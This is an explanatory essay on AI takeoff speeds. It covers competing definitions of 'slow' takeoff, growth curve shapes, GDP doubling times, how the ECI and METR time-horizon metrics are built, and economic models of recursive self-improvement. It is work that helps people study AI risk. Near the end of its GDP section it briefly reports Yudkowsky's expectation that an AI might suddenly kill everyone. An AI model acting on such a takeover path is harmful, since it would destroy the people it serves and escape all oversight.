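# Linear and exponential models of AI capability in a slow takeoff, and the GDP growth they imply

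## What is a slow takeoff, and what do linear and exponential growth mean?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a minor to a dominant influence on the world. Researchers have long disagreed about whether it would be slow or fast. Those who expect a slow takeoff think the economy will change greatly and visibly for years before the most powerful systems exist, while others expect the world to look more or less ordinary until shortly before those systems arrive. People therefore often describe a slow takeoff by its economic growth rate. Most of the thresholds they propose lie between 10% and 30% a year, compared with about 3% for the world economy in recent years.

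### Two meanings of "slow"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the older meaning of "slow takeoff" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a takeoff as the period between a machine reaching human-level general intelligence and reaching superintelligence, a level far beyond people in almost every intellectual field. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom models the speed of improvement as the effort going into a system divided by the difficulty of making it smarter. He expected the effort to rise once machines matched people and the difficulty probably to fall, so he thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely, but he did not rule out a slow one.

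Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the word a different meaning in 2018. By his definition, quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Weaker AI would therefore have already transformed the economy by the time the strongest AI arrives. A six-year takeoff could be slow by Christiano's definition but only "moderate" on Bostrom's scale. Even on the slow view, according to Planned Obsolescence's blog post *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the world would go from automated science to being unrecognisable within years.

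Bostrom defines takeoff by what machines can do, and Christiano by what happens to economic output. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish capabilities takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI improves around and beyond human level, from impact takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI's effect on the world increases. The two speeds can differ because a firm may need years to reorganise its work around a system that a laboratory finished in months.

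The post *gradual take off implies shorter timelines* explains why a gradual takeoff can bring powerful AI sooner than a sudden one. ("Timelines" are estimates of when powerful AI will arrive.) In a gradual takeoff, weak systems are already useful, so they speed up AI research, attract investment, and free people from other jobs to work on AI. In a sudden takeoff, AI is of little use until it crosses some threshold, so it does little to speed up research before then.

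As a hypothetical example, suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, is twenty years of research away at today's pace. If AI gives researchers no help along the way, they finish in year twenty. If its help makes research 10% faster each year than the year before, they finish in the twelfth year.

The argument depends on comparing two worlds in which AGI is equally hard to build. One commenter on the post instead fixes the date at which AI gets halfway to AGI, and has the sudden path rise sharply from that point. In that example, the sudden path takes twenty years in all and the gradual one takes twenty-five, even after counting the help from weaker systems. Another commenter points out that the extra money has no effect if AI research already has all the resources it can use.

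Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff, raises a more basic objection in Yudkowsky and Christiano's *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021). He argues that the two camps don't agree on a fixed date at which superintelligence comes within reach, because the date depends on how one thinks intelligence scales. He says people who expect a gradual takeoff usually also expect the large effects to come later. That seems true of the forecasters, many of whom expect gradual progress because they think each improvement is hard. But for a given difficulty, useful weak systems still bring the date forward, unless research is already saturated.

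All this makes "slow" an awkward word. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* warns that policymakers will take it to mean they have extra time, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. Others prefer "gradual" and "sudden". In the comments, several people doubt that any pair of words will do, because "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. They would rather state a start, an end and a unit of time, as in "a months-long takeoff".

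A smooth transition is not necessarily a long one. One commenter imagines that the first AI to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ computing operations to train, and superintelligence takes 10³⁴. Developers who steadily enlarge their training runs might reach both levels within a year, with no jump anywhere on the curve.

### Four shapes of growth

A curve's shape is separate from its speed. Four shapes often come up in arguments about AI. In the formulas below, x₀ is the starting value and t is the number of years since the start.

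Linear growth adds the same amount, a, in every period:

x(t) = x₀ + at

Exponential growth adds the same percentage, g, in every period:

x(t) = x₀(1 + g)ᵗ

A quantity that starts at 100 and gains 10 a year grows linearly, reaching 200 after ten years and 400 after thirty. If it gains 10% a year instead, it grows exponentially, reaching 259 after ten years and about 1,745 after thirty. Both gain 10 in the first year, because 10 is 10% of 100. After that, the linear series' percentage growth rate falls every year, because 10 is a smaller share of a larger total. It grows 5.3% in the tenth year, from 190 to 200, and 2.6% in the thirtieth.

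Exponential growth in this sense can be slow. An economy that grows by a steady 2% a year is growing exponentially, but few people living in it would call the change explosive.

In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with the level. In the simplest case the rate is proportional to the level, so that a quantity twice as large grows at twice the rate. If g₀ is the growth rate at the start, the formula is:

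x(t) = x₀ / (1 − g₀t)

If a hyperbolic quantity starts at 100 and initially grows at 10% a year, its first doubling takes five years, its second two and a half, and its third one and a quarter. As t approaches ten years, the value grows without bound, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Exponential growth has no such singularity because its value is finite at every date. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic formula must fail at some point before its singularity, but it can still describe a period in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

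A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. It looks exponential at first, then roughly linear, and then it levels off. The standard version is the logistic curve, where K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate far below the ceiling, and e is the constant 2.718:

x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1)e⁻ʳᵗ)

The table follows all four from the same start. The sigmoid has a ceiling of 1,000 and an r of 0.1.

| Years | Linear, +10 a year | Exponential, 10% a year | Hyperbolic, 10% at the start | Sigmoid, ceiling 1,000 |
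|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 200 | 155 |
| 8 | 180 | 214 | 500 | 198 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | no finite value | 232 |
| 20 | 300 | 673 | – | 451 |
| 30 | 400 | 1,745 | – | 691 |
| 50 | 600 | 11,739 | – | 943 |

After five years, the linear, exponential and sigmoid series are within 11 points of each other, too close to tell apart with noisy measurements. By year fifty, the exponential is more than twelve times the sigmoid. A forecaster with a short record therefore needs a theory of what drives the growth as well as a curve that fits the data.

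Charts of AI progress and economic history often have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 200 to 400. An exponential series multiplies by the same factor every year, so it climbs the same distance every year, forming a straight line. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives log x(t) = log x₀ + t × log(1 + g), the equation of a line with slope log(1 + g). A steeper line means a higher percentage growth rate. On the same axis, linear growth appears as a curve that flattens over time, and hyperbolic growth as one that steepens. A person who looks at such a chart and calls the trend "linear" usually means that it is exponential.

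### Output and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Economists count only final goods and services to avoid counting the same thing twice. For example, the price of a loaf of bread already includes the flour, so they leave out the baker's purchase of flour. Gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the whole world, which Christiano's test calls "world output".

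Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, so that a rise in prices alone does not count as an increase in production. Growth rates in the takeoff debate are growth rates of real GDP. To make the adjustment, statisticians must judge how much weight to give each good, which becomes harder when some goods get drastically cheaper and others hardly change in price.

Christiano's test uses total GDP, not GDP per head, which is GDP divided by population. If output grows by 3% and population by 1%, output per head grows by about 2%. Total output can double without making the average person better off if the population doubles too.

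A growth rate is easier to picture as a doubling time, the number of years a quantity takes to double if the rate stays constant. For annual growth g, written as a decimal, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Real growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
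| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

A common way to estimate doubling time in years is to divide 70 by the annual percentage growth rate. This works well at ordinary rates, giving 35 years for 2%, but it underestimates the doubling time at the higher rates in this debate. For 30% it gives 2.3 years instead of 2.6, and for 100% it gives 0.7 years instead of one.

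The table also shows how far apart the camps are. Planned Obsolescence describes people who think AGI will only keep growth in the leading economies at 2% for a while longer, or raise it by half a percentage point. Going from 2% to 2.5% shortens the doubling time from 35 years to 28. At 30%, an economy doubles more than ten times in those 28 years.

Steady growth in one part of the economy can look abrupt in the total. The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* illustrates this by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. If the ordinary part starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year, while the AI part starts at 0.1 and doubles every year, total output grows by 4.4% in the fifth year, which could pass for normal variation. It then grows by 12% in the eighth year and 30% in the tenth.

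In this example, output still doubles over four years without ever doubling in one, so the takeoff would count as slow. If the AI part were accelerating, the total could double within a year before any four-year doubling was complete. The takeoff would then count as fast under Christiano's test, even though the technology had advanced without a jump.

Yudkowsky thinks world GDP will most likely keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within moments, in which case GDP figures would provide no warning.

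## Does the shape of the curve depend on how capability is measured?

Unlike GDP, which is measured in money, AI capability has no agreed unit, so anyone who plots it must first choose a measure. The same models show nearly linear progress on one of the two most popular measures and exponential progress on the other.

The straight line comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. The exponential comes from the "time horizon" used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The table combines Epoch AI's ECI scores with the time horizons listed for four leading models in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

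| Model | Release | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 12 hours |

Between successive models, the ECI rises by 9 to 12 points a year. A fuller list of models gives a steeper line since September 2024, but Epoch AI still describes it as linear. The time horizon, by contrast, grows by 36 minutes in the first 21 months, 140 minutes in the next eight months, and nine hours in the last six months.

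### How Epoch AI builds the index

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because it only distinguishes between models that get some of its questions right and some wrong. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-4 scores 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-5 scores 87% on the competition problems, but 25% on the much harder FrontierMath. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

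Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. For a score to rise from 20% to 80%, α(C − D) has to rise by 2.77, which takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI (2.77 divided by each slope).

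Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models tested on both. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the straight line does not come from an assumption about time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, stresses this point and also finds a linear rise in estimated capability.

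Finally, Epoch AI shifts and stretches the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, two values set by convention.

### How METR builds the time horizon

METR starts from a suite of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. The shortest take about a second and most of the longest up to sixteen hours. A model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

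P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

This is the ECI equation with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. The main difference is that Epoch AI infers difficulty from AI models' scores, while METR takes it from human working times.

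The post *How to game the METR plot* shows how few tasks can decide the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but on none of the six lasting two to four hours. The curve had to fit both results, and it crossed 50% at 59 minutes. The suite had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models advanced during 2025.

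Adding tasks can also change the estimates for models already tested. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the measured trend steeper, although the models had not changed.

### From equal gains to equal multiples

If METR had spread its tasks evenly across doublings of length, it would have as many tasks of one to two minutes as of two to four minutes, and so on. There are about sixteen doublings between one second and sixteen hours, so each doubling of a model's horizon would let it do roughly another sixteenth of the tasks, raising its score by about six percentage points.

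The real suite is less even, but Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, finds almost the same figure in METR's results: each six points of score go with about one doubling of the horizon. If S is the score in percent, and S₀ and h₀ are the starting score and horizon, then:

h = h₀ × 2^((S − S₀)/6)

Models that gain 12 points a year therefore quadruple their horizon every year. Their score grows linearly and their horizon exponentially, though both are calculated from the same successes and failures.

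A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* gives a real example. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on the suite, GPT-5 about 70% and the earlier model o3 about 66%, but Opus 4.5 had roughly twice the horizon of GPT-5 and three times that of o3. The formula gives ratios of 1.8 and 2.8. The commenter suggests that if METR had plotted the raw scores, sceptics could have used the chart to argue that a year of enormous investment had added only ten points.

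The post also argues that the exponential follows almost automatically from fitting a logistic curve. Its author fixed β at 0.7, used only each model's overall accuracy, and still recovered the trend. But a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, fitted a different kind of curve and also got an exponential. Another commenter found a similar trend without fitting an overall curve, using only the tasks close to each length. The post's author conceded that the logistic curve probably doesn't matter.

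The employee attributes the exponential trend to task lengths that are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and raw scores that have risen at a roughly steady rate. Scores could instead have stalled, or long tasks could have been no harder for models than short ones, so the trend is a real finding about how models perform on tasks of different lengths. But it does not establish that capability grows exponentially.

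### What "exponential" requires of a unit

Scales differ in which comparisons they support. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale such as Celsius, equal steps also stand for equal amounts, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the point at which water freezes. "Twice as much" makes sense only on a ratio scale, such as Kelvin, which also has a true zero.

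Linear growth, with its equal steps, therefore needs at least an interval scale, and exponential growth, with its equal percentages, needs a ratio scale.

The ECI is at best an interval scale. A rise from 130 to 150 is 15%, but if Epoch AI had set the same two models at 30 and 50, the rise would have been 67%. According to Lewis, GPT-5 scored 2.7 in an early version of the index. The ECI's yearly percentage growth is therefore meaningless, but one can still ask whether its yearly gains are getting bigger.

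Time horizon is a ratio scale of task length, with a true zero, so two hours is twice one hour. To conclude from it that capability is growing exponentially, one must also assume that capability is proportional to task length. Lewis argues that no existing measurement can establish that proportionality.

Some algebra shows why. Take the ECI equation and define K = eᶜ and E = eᴰ, so that K is another way of writing a model's capability and E another way of writing a benchmark's difficulty. The equation becomes:

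score = Kᵅ / (Kᵅ + Eᵅ)

The version that uses K predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark as the version that uses C, so no test result could be evidence for one over the other. But adding a fixed amount to C multiplies K by a fixed factor, so a straight line in C is an exponential in K, just as a straight line in log h is an exponential in h.

Chess similarly has two scales, rating and strength. A player's rating can be converted into a strength, and doubling the strength doubles the odds of beating any given opponent. Strength is therefore a ratio scale of winning odds, but Lewis doubts that a computer that never loses to a person is thousands of times better at chess, because much of its advantage comes from never making a clear mistake.

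Lewis disputes the argument that C is preferable because it gives the simplest equation. He argues that the even spacing of C depends on assuming that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. He sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all fit this pattern. If each benchmark can have its own rising curve, any transformation that keeps the models in the same order fits the data equally well.

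Lewis doesn't think swapping the logistic for another shared curve would change the overall picture much. Even replacing ECI scores with simple rankings gives a similar chart, with a correlation of about 0.97. But rankings measure speed poorly, because a company could release one large advance as a hundred small upgrades and seem to have made a hundred steps of progress.

Another difficulty is that people design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Lewis suspects that the steeper slopes account for part of the apparent acceleration in 2024, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive.

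Lewis also tests the assumption that capability is proportional to time horizon by working out what it implies. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so this one upgrade would count as a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. Measurement error could explain this case, since METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. But any quantity that more than doubles between two models will produce the same result, and adding a constant or changing the unit does not prevent it.

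How much this example proves depends on what "capability" means. It counts against treating time horizon as a measure of intelligence, but much less against treating it as a measure of useful work. A factory that triples its annual output has added more than it ever produced in a year before, and no one finds that absurd.

Lewis proposes that the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A child might take weeks with a textbook to solve a problem that a mathematician solves in minutes, even though the mathematician isn't thousands of times more able. In that case, the logarithm of the horizon would be a more natural measure of capability, and progress would look roughly linear. He admits that this is an interpretation, and that our intuitions about ability may be logarithmic, as our senses of brightness and loudness roughly are.

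### Replies from METR, Epoch AI and those who would count money

In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, a member of the METR team objects to the idea that the method would turn any steady improvement into an exponential. The team built its suite to span a wide range of task lengths, and most of the empirical work went into checking that a model's success rate follows a logistic curve as human time increases. Many other benchmarks cover too narrow a range of lengths to test this, and on some of them, task length is a poor predictor of difficulty for models.

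The same person thinks it is natural for time to grow exponentially with complexity, because complex tasks are made up of simpler ones. Buying groceries, for instance, consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. If each task contains three tasks from the level below, every extra level of complexity triples the time. This helps explain why the times people take on tasks spread out as they do, but it is compatible with Lewis's view, because a model that climbed one level a year would improve linearly when measured in levels and exponentially when measured in hours.

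The METR team member points out that the user of a model with twice the horizon steps in half as often but has twice as much unfamiliar code to understand each time, so the model doesn't feel twice as good. Doubling the horizon might make long tasks only about 1.2 times faster, though that number is a guess.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* defends the even spacing of the index more cautiously. It says a ten-point gain should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but other things people care about need not rise in step with it. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. Across the four models in the table above, a doubling corresponds to closer to four points. Epoch AI can therefore consistently hold that the ECI grows linearly and the time horizon exponentially. But benchmark scores alone can't show that ten points at the top of the scale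 equal ten points at the bottom, because the equation assumes they do.

Some people would rather stop looking for a scale of general ability. The post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking specific milestones and real quantities, such as how widely people use AI, what they would pay for it and how much it affects the economy. Lewis also regards economic measures as the least bad option. They are more relevant to GDP growth because employers pay for work and don't need a theory of intelligence to do so.

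Task length is arguably an economic unit, since employers often pay by the hour. But an hour of work on a test may not be worth as much as an hour on the job. METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check, as Lee notes, whereas many jobs involve other people, shifting goals and results that colleagues might disagree about. According to Lewis, METR's studies of software engineers found that AI first slowed them down by 20% and later sped them up by about 20%, with many caveats, while the horizon rose from roughly one hour to five. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon on real research work inside OpenAI is much shorter than METR's chart suggests and has been growing more slowly.

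METR has also tried measuring capability in dollars, using an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement for the same cost. The AI is cheaper than the person only below that budget. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

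Dollars have a true zero and are directly relevant to whether a firm would use the system. But a model that goes from $0 to $3,300 has no percentage growth rate, because calculating one would mean dividing by zero. One contest also covers only a tiny part of the economy. Combining many kinds of work into one figure would require deciding how much weight to give each, as statisticians do for real GDP.

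### Claims that survive a change of unit

Suppose four models in successive years score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some scale, so progress is linear. If we square the scores to get 1, 4, 9 and 16, the yearly gains grow from 3 to 5 to 7, and progress seems to accelerate. If we take square roots instead, it seems to slow down. The models stay in the same order on all three scales, and each year's model is still the first to reach its level.

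| Claim | What the scale must have | Does it survive any order-preserving change? |
|---|---|---|
| Model A is ahead of model B | An order | Yes |
| AI first reached a given level in a given month | An order | Yes |
| Progress has sped up | Equal steps | No |
| Model A is twice as capable as model B | Equal steps and a true zero | No |

Claims of acceleration often assume that each point on the scale represents an equal gain in capability. In November 2026, METR published a review of internal data from the AI company Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate is based on a benchmark index, which Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* identifies as the ECI. Moving the index's zero or changing the size of all its points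 equally wouldn't affect the 1.9, but stretching one part of the scale more than another would. The finding is still informative because Epoch AI designed the index before anyone knew the result, but "1.9 times as fast" means 1.9 times as many index points a year.

Switching to a different measure is riskier than rescaling the same one, because it can change how models rank. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 score almost the same on the ECI (149.97 and 150.00), but Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of nearly five hours and GPT-5 has one of about three. The choice of measure also divided reactions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Many people were alarmed by its position on METR's chart, but Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it was not far off the trend on the ECI.

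Unlike the shape of the curve, the date when a model can first complete a day's work half the time is the same whether the chart shows hours or their logarithm. A forecast of that date also stays the same, provided the forecaster converts the curve along with the unit.

Forecasts diverge when people disagree about which quantity will keep rising steadily. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the horizon in the first table rose from 3 hours to 12. If it gained another nine hours every six months, it would reach a 40-hour working week in about nineteen months. If it quadrupled every six months, it would get there in about five. Both calculations use the same two measurements, so choosing between them requires an explanation of what makes AI improve.

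## What makes capability grow linearly, exponentially or faster?

Economists who study innovation treat technology as something that research produces. They ask how much faster progress becomes with more researchers, and whether past progress makes the next step easier or harder. An equation that goes back to a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones combines the two questions:

dA/dt = k · R^λ · A^(1−β)

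A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and k is a constant that makes the units match. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more input is used at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress gets as the technology advances.

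Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = k · R^λ · A^(−β). If β is 1 and research stays the same, the growth rate halves each time A doubles. If β is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on A. If β is negative, past discoveries help so much that the growth rate rises as A grows.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the equation to AI. In the paper, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles if better methods halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. By one measure, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, by which time developers could match the 2019 model GPT-2 with one seven-hundredth of the training time.

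### A fixed research effort

If R is constant, the equation's solution is A(t) = A₀(1 + βg₀t)^(1/β), where A₀ and g₀ are the initial level and growth rate. When β is 0, this becomes the exponential A₀ · e^(g₀t). Each series in the table starts at 100 with a growth rate of 10% a year.

| β | Shape | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Slower than linear | 173 | 265 |
| 1 | Linear | 200 | 400 |
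| 0.5 | Between linear and exponential | 225 | 625 |
| 0 | Exponential | 272 | 2,009 |
| −1 | Hyperbolic | no finite value | – |

When β is 1, A disappears from the original equation, so the same researchers add the same amount every year. When β is 0, the yearly gain is proportional to A. (The exponential reaches 272 after ten years, not the 259 of the earlier example, because growth here compounds continuously instead of once a year.)

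### A growing research effort

In practice, research inputs grow. Suppose R grows at a steady rate n. The growth rate g then rises or falls, in percentage terms, at the rate λn − βg. Growth that is too fast makes this negative, so g falls, and growth that is too slow makes it positive, so g rises. As long as β is positive, g settles where the two terms balance:

g = λn/β

For example, if λ is 1, β is 2 and research grows by 6% a year, technology's growth rate settles at 3% a year. If technology were growing at 5%, λn − βg would be 6% − 10% = −4%, and its growth rate would fall from 5% to about 4.8% over the next year.

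With β at 1, the same technology therefore grows linearly when the number of researchers is fixed and exponentially when that number grows exponentially. Exponential growth doesn't show that a technology is improving itself, because its developers may have been spending exponentially more on it. AI developers have increased their spending this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading laboratories doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

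If the inputs stopped growing, progress would continue but slow down. In the example with 3% growth and a β of 2, the growth rate would fall to 1.9% after ten years.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated how hard progress has become. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that these estimates imply a λ/β of about 0.32 for US total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. At that value, research that grows by 3% a year raises productivity by about 1% a year, and doubling productivity takes about 8.7 times as much research (2^(1/0.32)).

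These numbers bear on Bostrom's model of takeoff speed, in which he calls the effort "optimisation power" and the difficulty "recalcitrance":

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

In the research equation, optimisation power corresponds to k · R^λ and recalcitrance to A^(β−1). As technology advances, recalcitrance stays constant if β is 1, falls if β is below 1, and rises if β is above 1. Bostrom thought it would probably fall for AI, but in the American economy it has risen steeply. If λ is 1, a λ/β ratio of 0.32 means that β is about 3.1, so each doubling of productivity more than quadruples recalcitrance.

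Productivity across a whole economy is a rough guide to how fast AI software will improve, since the software may have more easy improvements left. Once AI can do research, optimisation power also rises as AI improves.

### When AI does the research

Suppose that AI takes over all research, and that research input rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives:

dA/dt = k · A^(1+λ−β)

This has the same form as the equation for a fixed research effort, so the earlier table applies with β − λ in place of β. Growth is exponential if λ equals β, because the extra research exactly offsets the extra difficulty. It is hyperbolic if λ is larger than β, and linear if β exceeds λ by 1.

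Automating research is therefore not enough to produce an intelligence explosion. With Bloom's ratio and a λ of 1, β − λ is 2.1, and progress would be slower than linear even if research were fully automated. By contrast, I. J. Good, the mathematician who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

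Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between ideas that people often group together as "recursive self-improvement". AI research is automatable when AI can do it as well as people at the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining when capability growth keeps speeding up with a fixed number of people and a fixed amount of computing power. They use "intelligence explosion" only for capability that becomes infinite in finite time, as in the hyperbolic formula.

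*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this last outcome is harder to reach than economists' models imply. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a new model takes time to build before it can help with the next. Growth can become infinite at a finite date only if this "generation time" shrinks rapidly towards zero.

The hyperbolic series in the table starts at 100 and becomes infinite in year ten. If each improvement takes effect only once a year, the series reaches 613 in year ten, 1,966 in year twelve and about 39,800 in year fourteen. It still grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date.

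Research input may also rise much more slowly than intelligence. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, considers a machine whose rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Raising its intelligence from 100 to 10,000 would only double that rate, because log 10,000 is twice log 100. Its intelligence would grow like T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than linear growth. It is unknown whether AI design works this way.

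### Chollet's argument for linear progress

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), AI researcher François Chollet goes further and argues that science advances linearly even when its resources grow exponentially. He notes that the number of scientists grew roughly tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, yet he thinks physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before.

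He explains this by arguing that the first people in a field make the easy, important discoveries, so the effort needed for the next one keeps multiplying. If each step takes twice as much effort as the last, and resources double every ten years, the field keeps advancing one step a decade. Difficulty rises exponentially with progress in his account but only as a power of A in the research equation, which is why growing inputs produce exponential growth there.

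Chollet supports the idea with a simulation. He creates 100 possible discoveries and gives each a random impact and a random required effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 points of effort each, and choose the remaining discoveries that give them the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieves an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

Chollet's three figures fall by 61% and then by 21%. This doesn't fit the exponential decline he describes, in which they would fall by the same percentage each time. They are much closer to a rule in which total impact grows with the square root of total effort. That rule gives totals of 801, 1,133 and 1,387 after one, two and three researchers, and Chollet's totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357.

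The square-root rule is the research equation with λ = 1 and β = 2. If effort grows exponentially under this rule, impact also grows exponentially, at half the rate, until the field runs out of discoveries. The simulation therefore supports diminishing returns but not linear progress.

Chollet also models an AI that improves itself. Each discovery speeds up the next, but has only a constant fraction of the previous one's impact. If the first is worth 1 and each later one is worth half as much as the one before, the total can never exceed 2. The AI's speed levels off while the impact of its discoveries keeps shrinking, so progress fades towards zero. He allows that progress might look exponential at first, and that exponentially growing resources could keep it linear. This conclusion follows from assuming that impact shrinks by a constant factor, which limits the total. If the second discovery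 were instead worth 1/2, the third 1/3, the fourth 1/4 and so on, the total would have no limit.

In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), Chollet argued that civilisation has been improving its own problem-solving for a long time and has made only linear progress. When one part of a system improves, he wrote, other parts become bottlenecks. He also denied that researchers' brains were ever a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

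The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, published *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* in 2017. The reply cites world GDP as a counterexample to Chollet's claim that self-improving systems don't grow exponentially in practice. For GDP to have kept growing, every necessary input must have kept up, or people must have found a way around those that didn't.

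MIRI answers Chollet's claim about brains with a thought experiment. If AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, but with no new physical experiments, progress might become only 50 times faster, which is still an enormous change. Making computers a thousand times faster might speed up research at most fivefold. These guesses correspond to a λ of about 0.57 for thinking speed and at most 0.23 for computing power.

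GDP has grown exponentially, which refutes the claim that no real system does. But population, capital and research grew along with it, so GDP growth doesn't show what a fixed research effort would achieve. MIRI largely accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear, and attributes this to badly run institutions and perhaps a limited amount of physics left to discover.

Part of the disagreement is about units. Chollet judges how much better people understand the world, while GDP measures output. If each step in understanding doubled what people could produce, understanding would grow linearly and output exponentially. Computing has shown a similar pattern. Thompson and colleagues (2022), cited in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, found that exponential improvements in hardware brought linear gains.

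### How strong is the feedback today?

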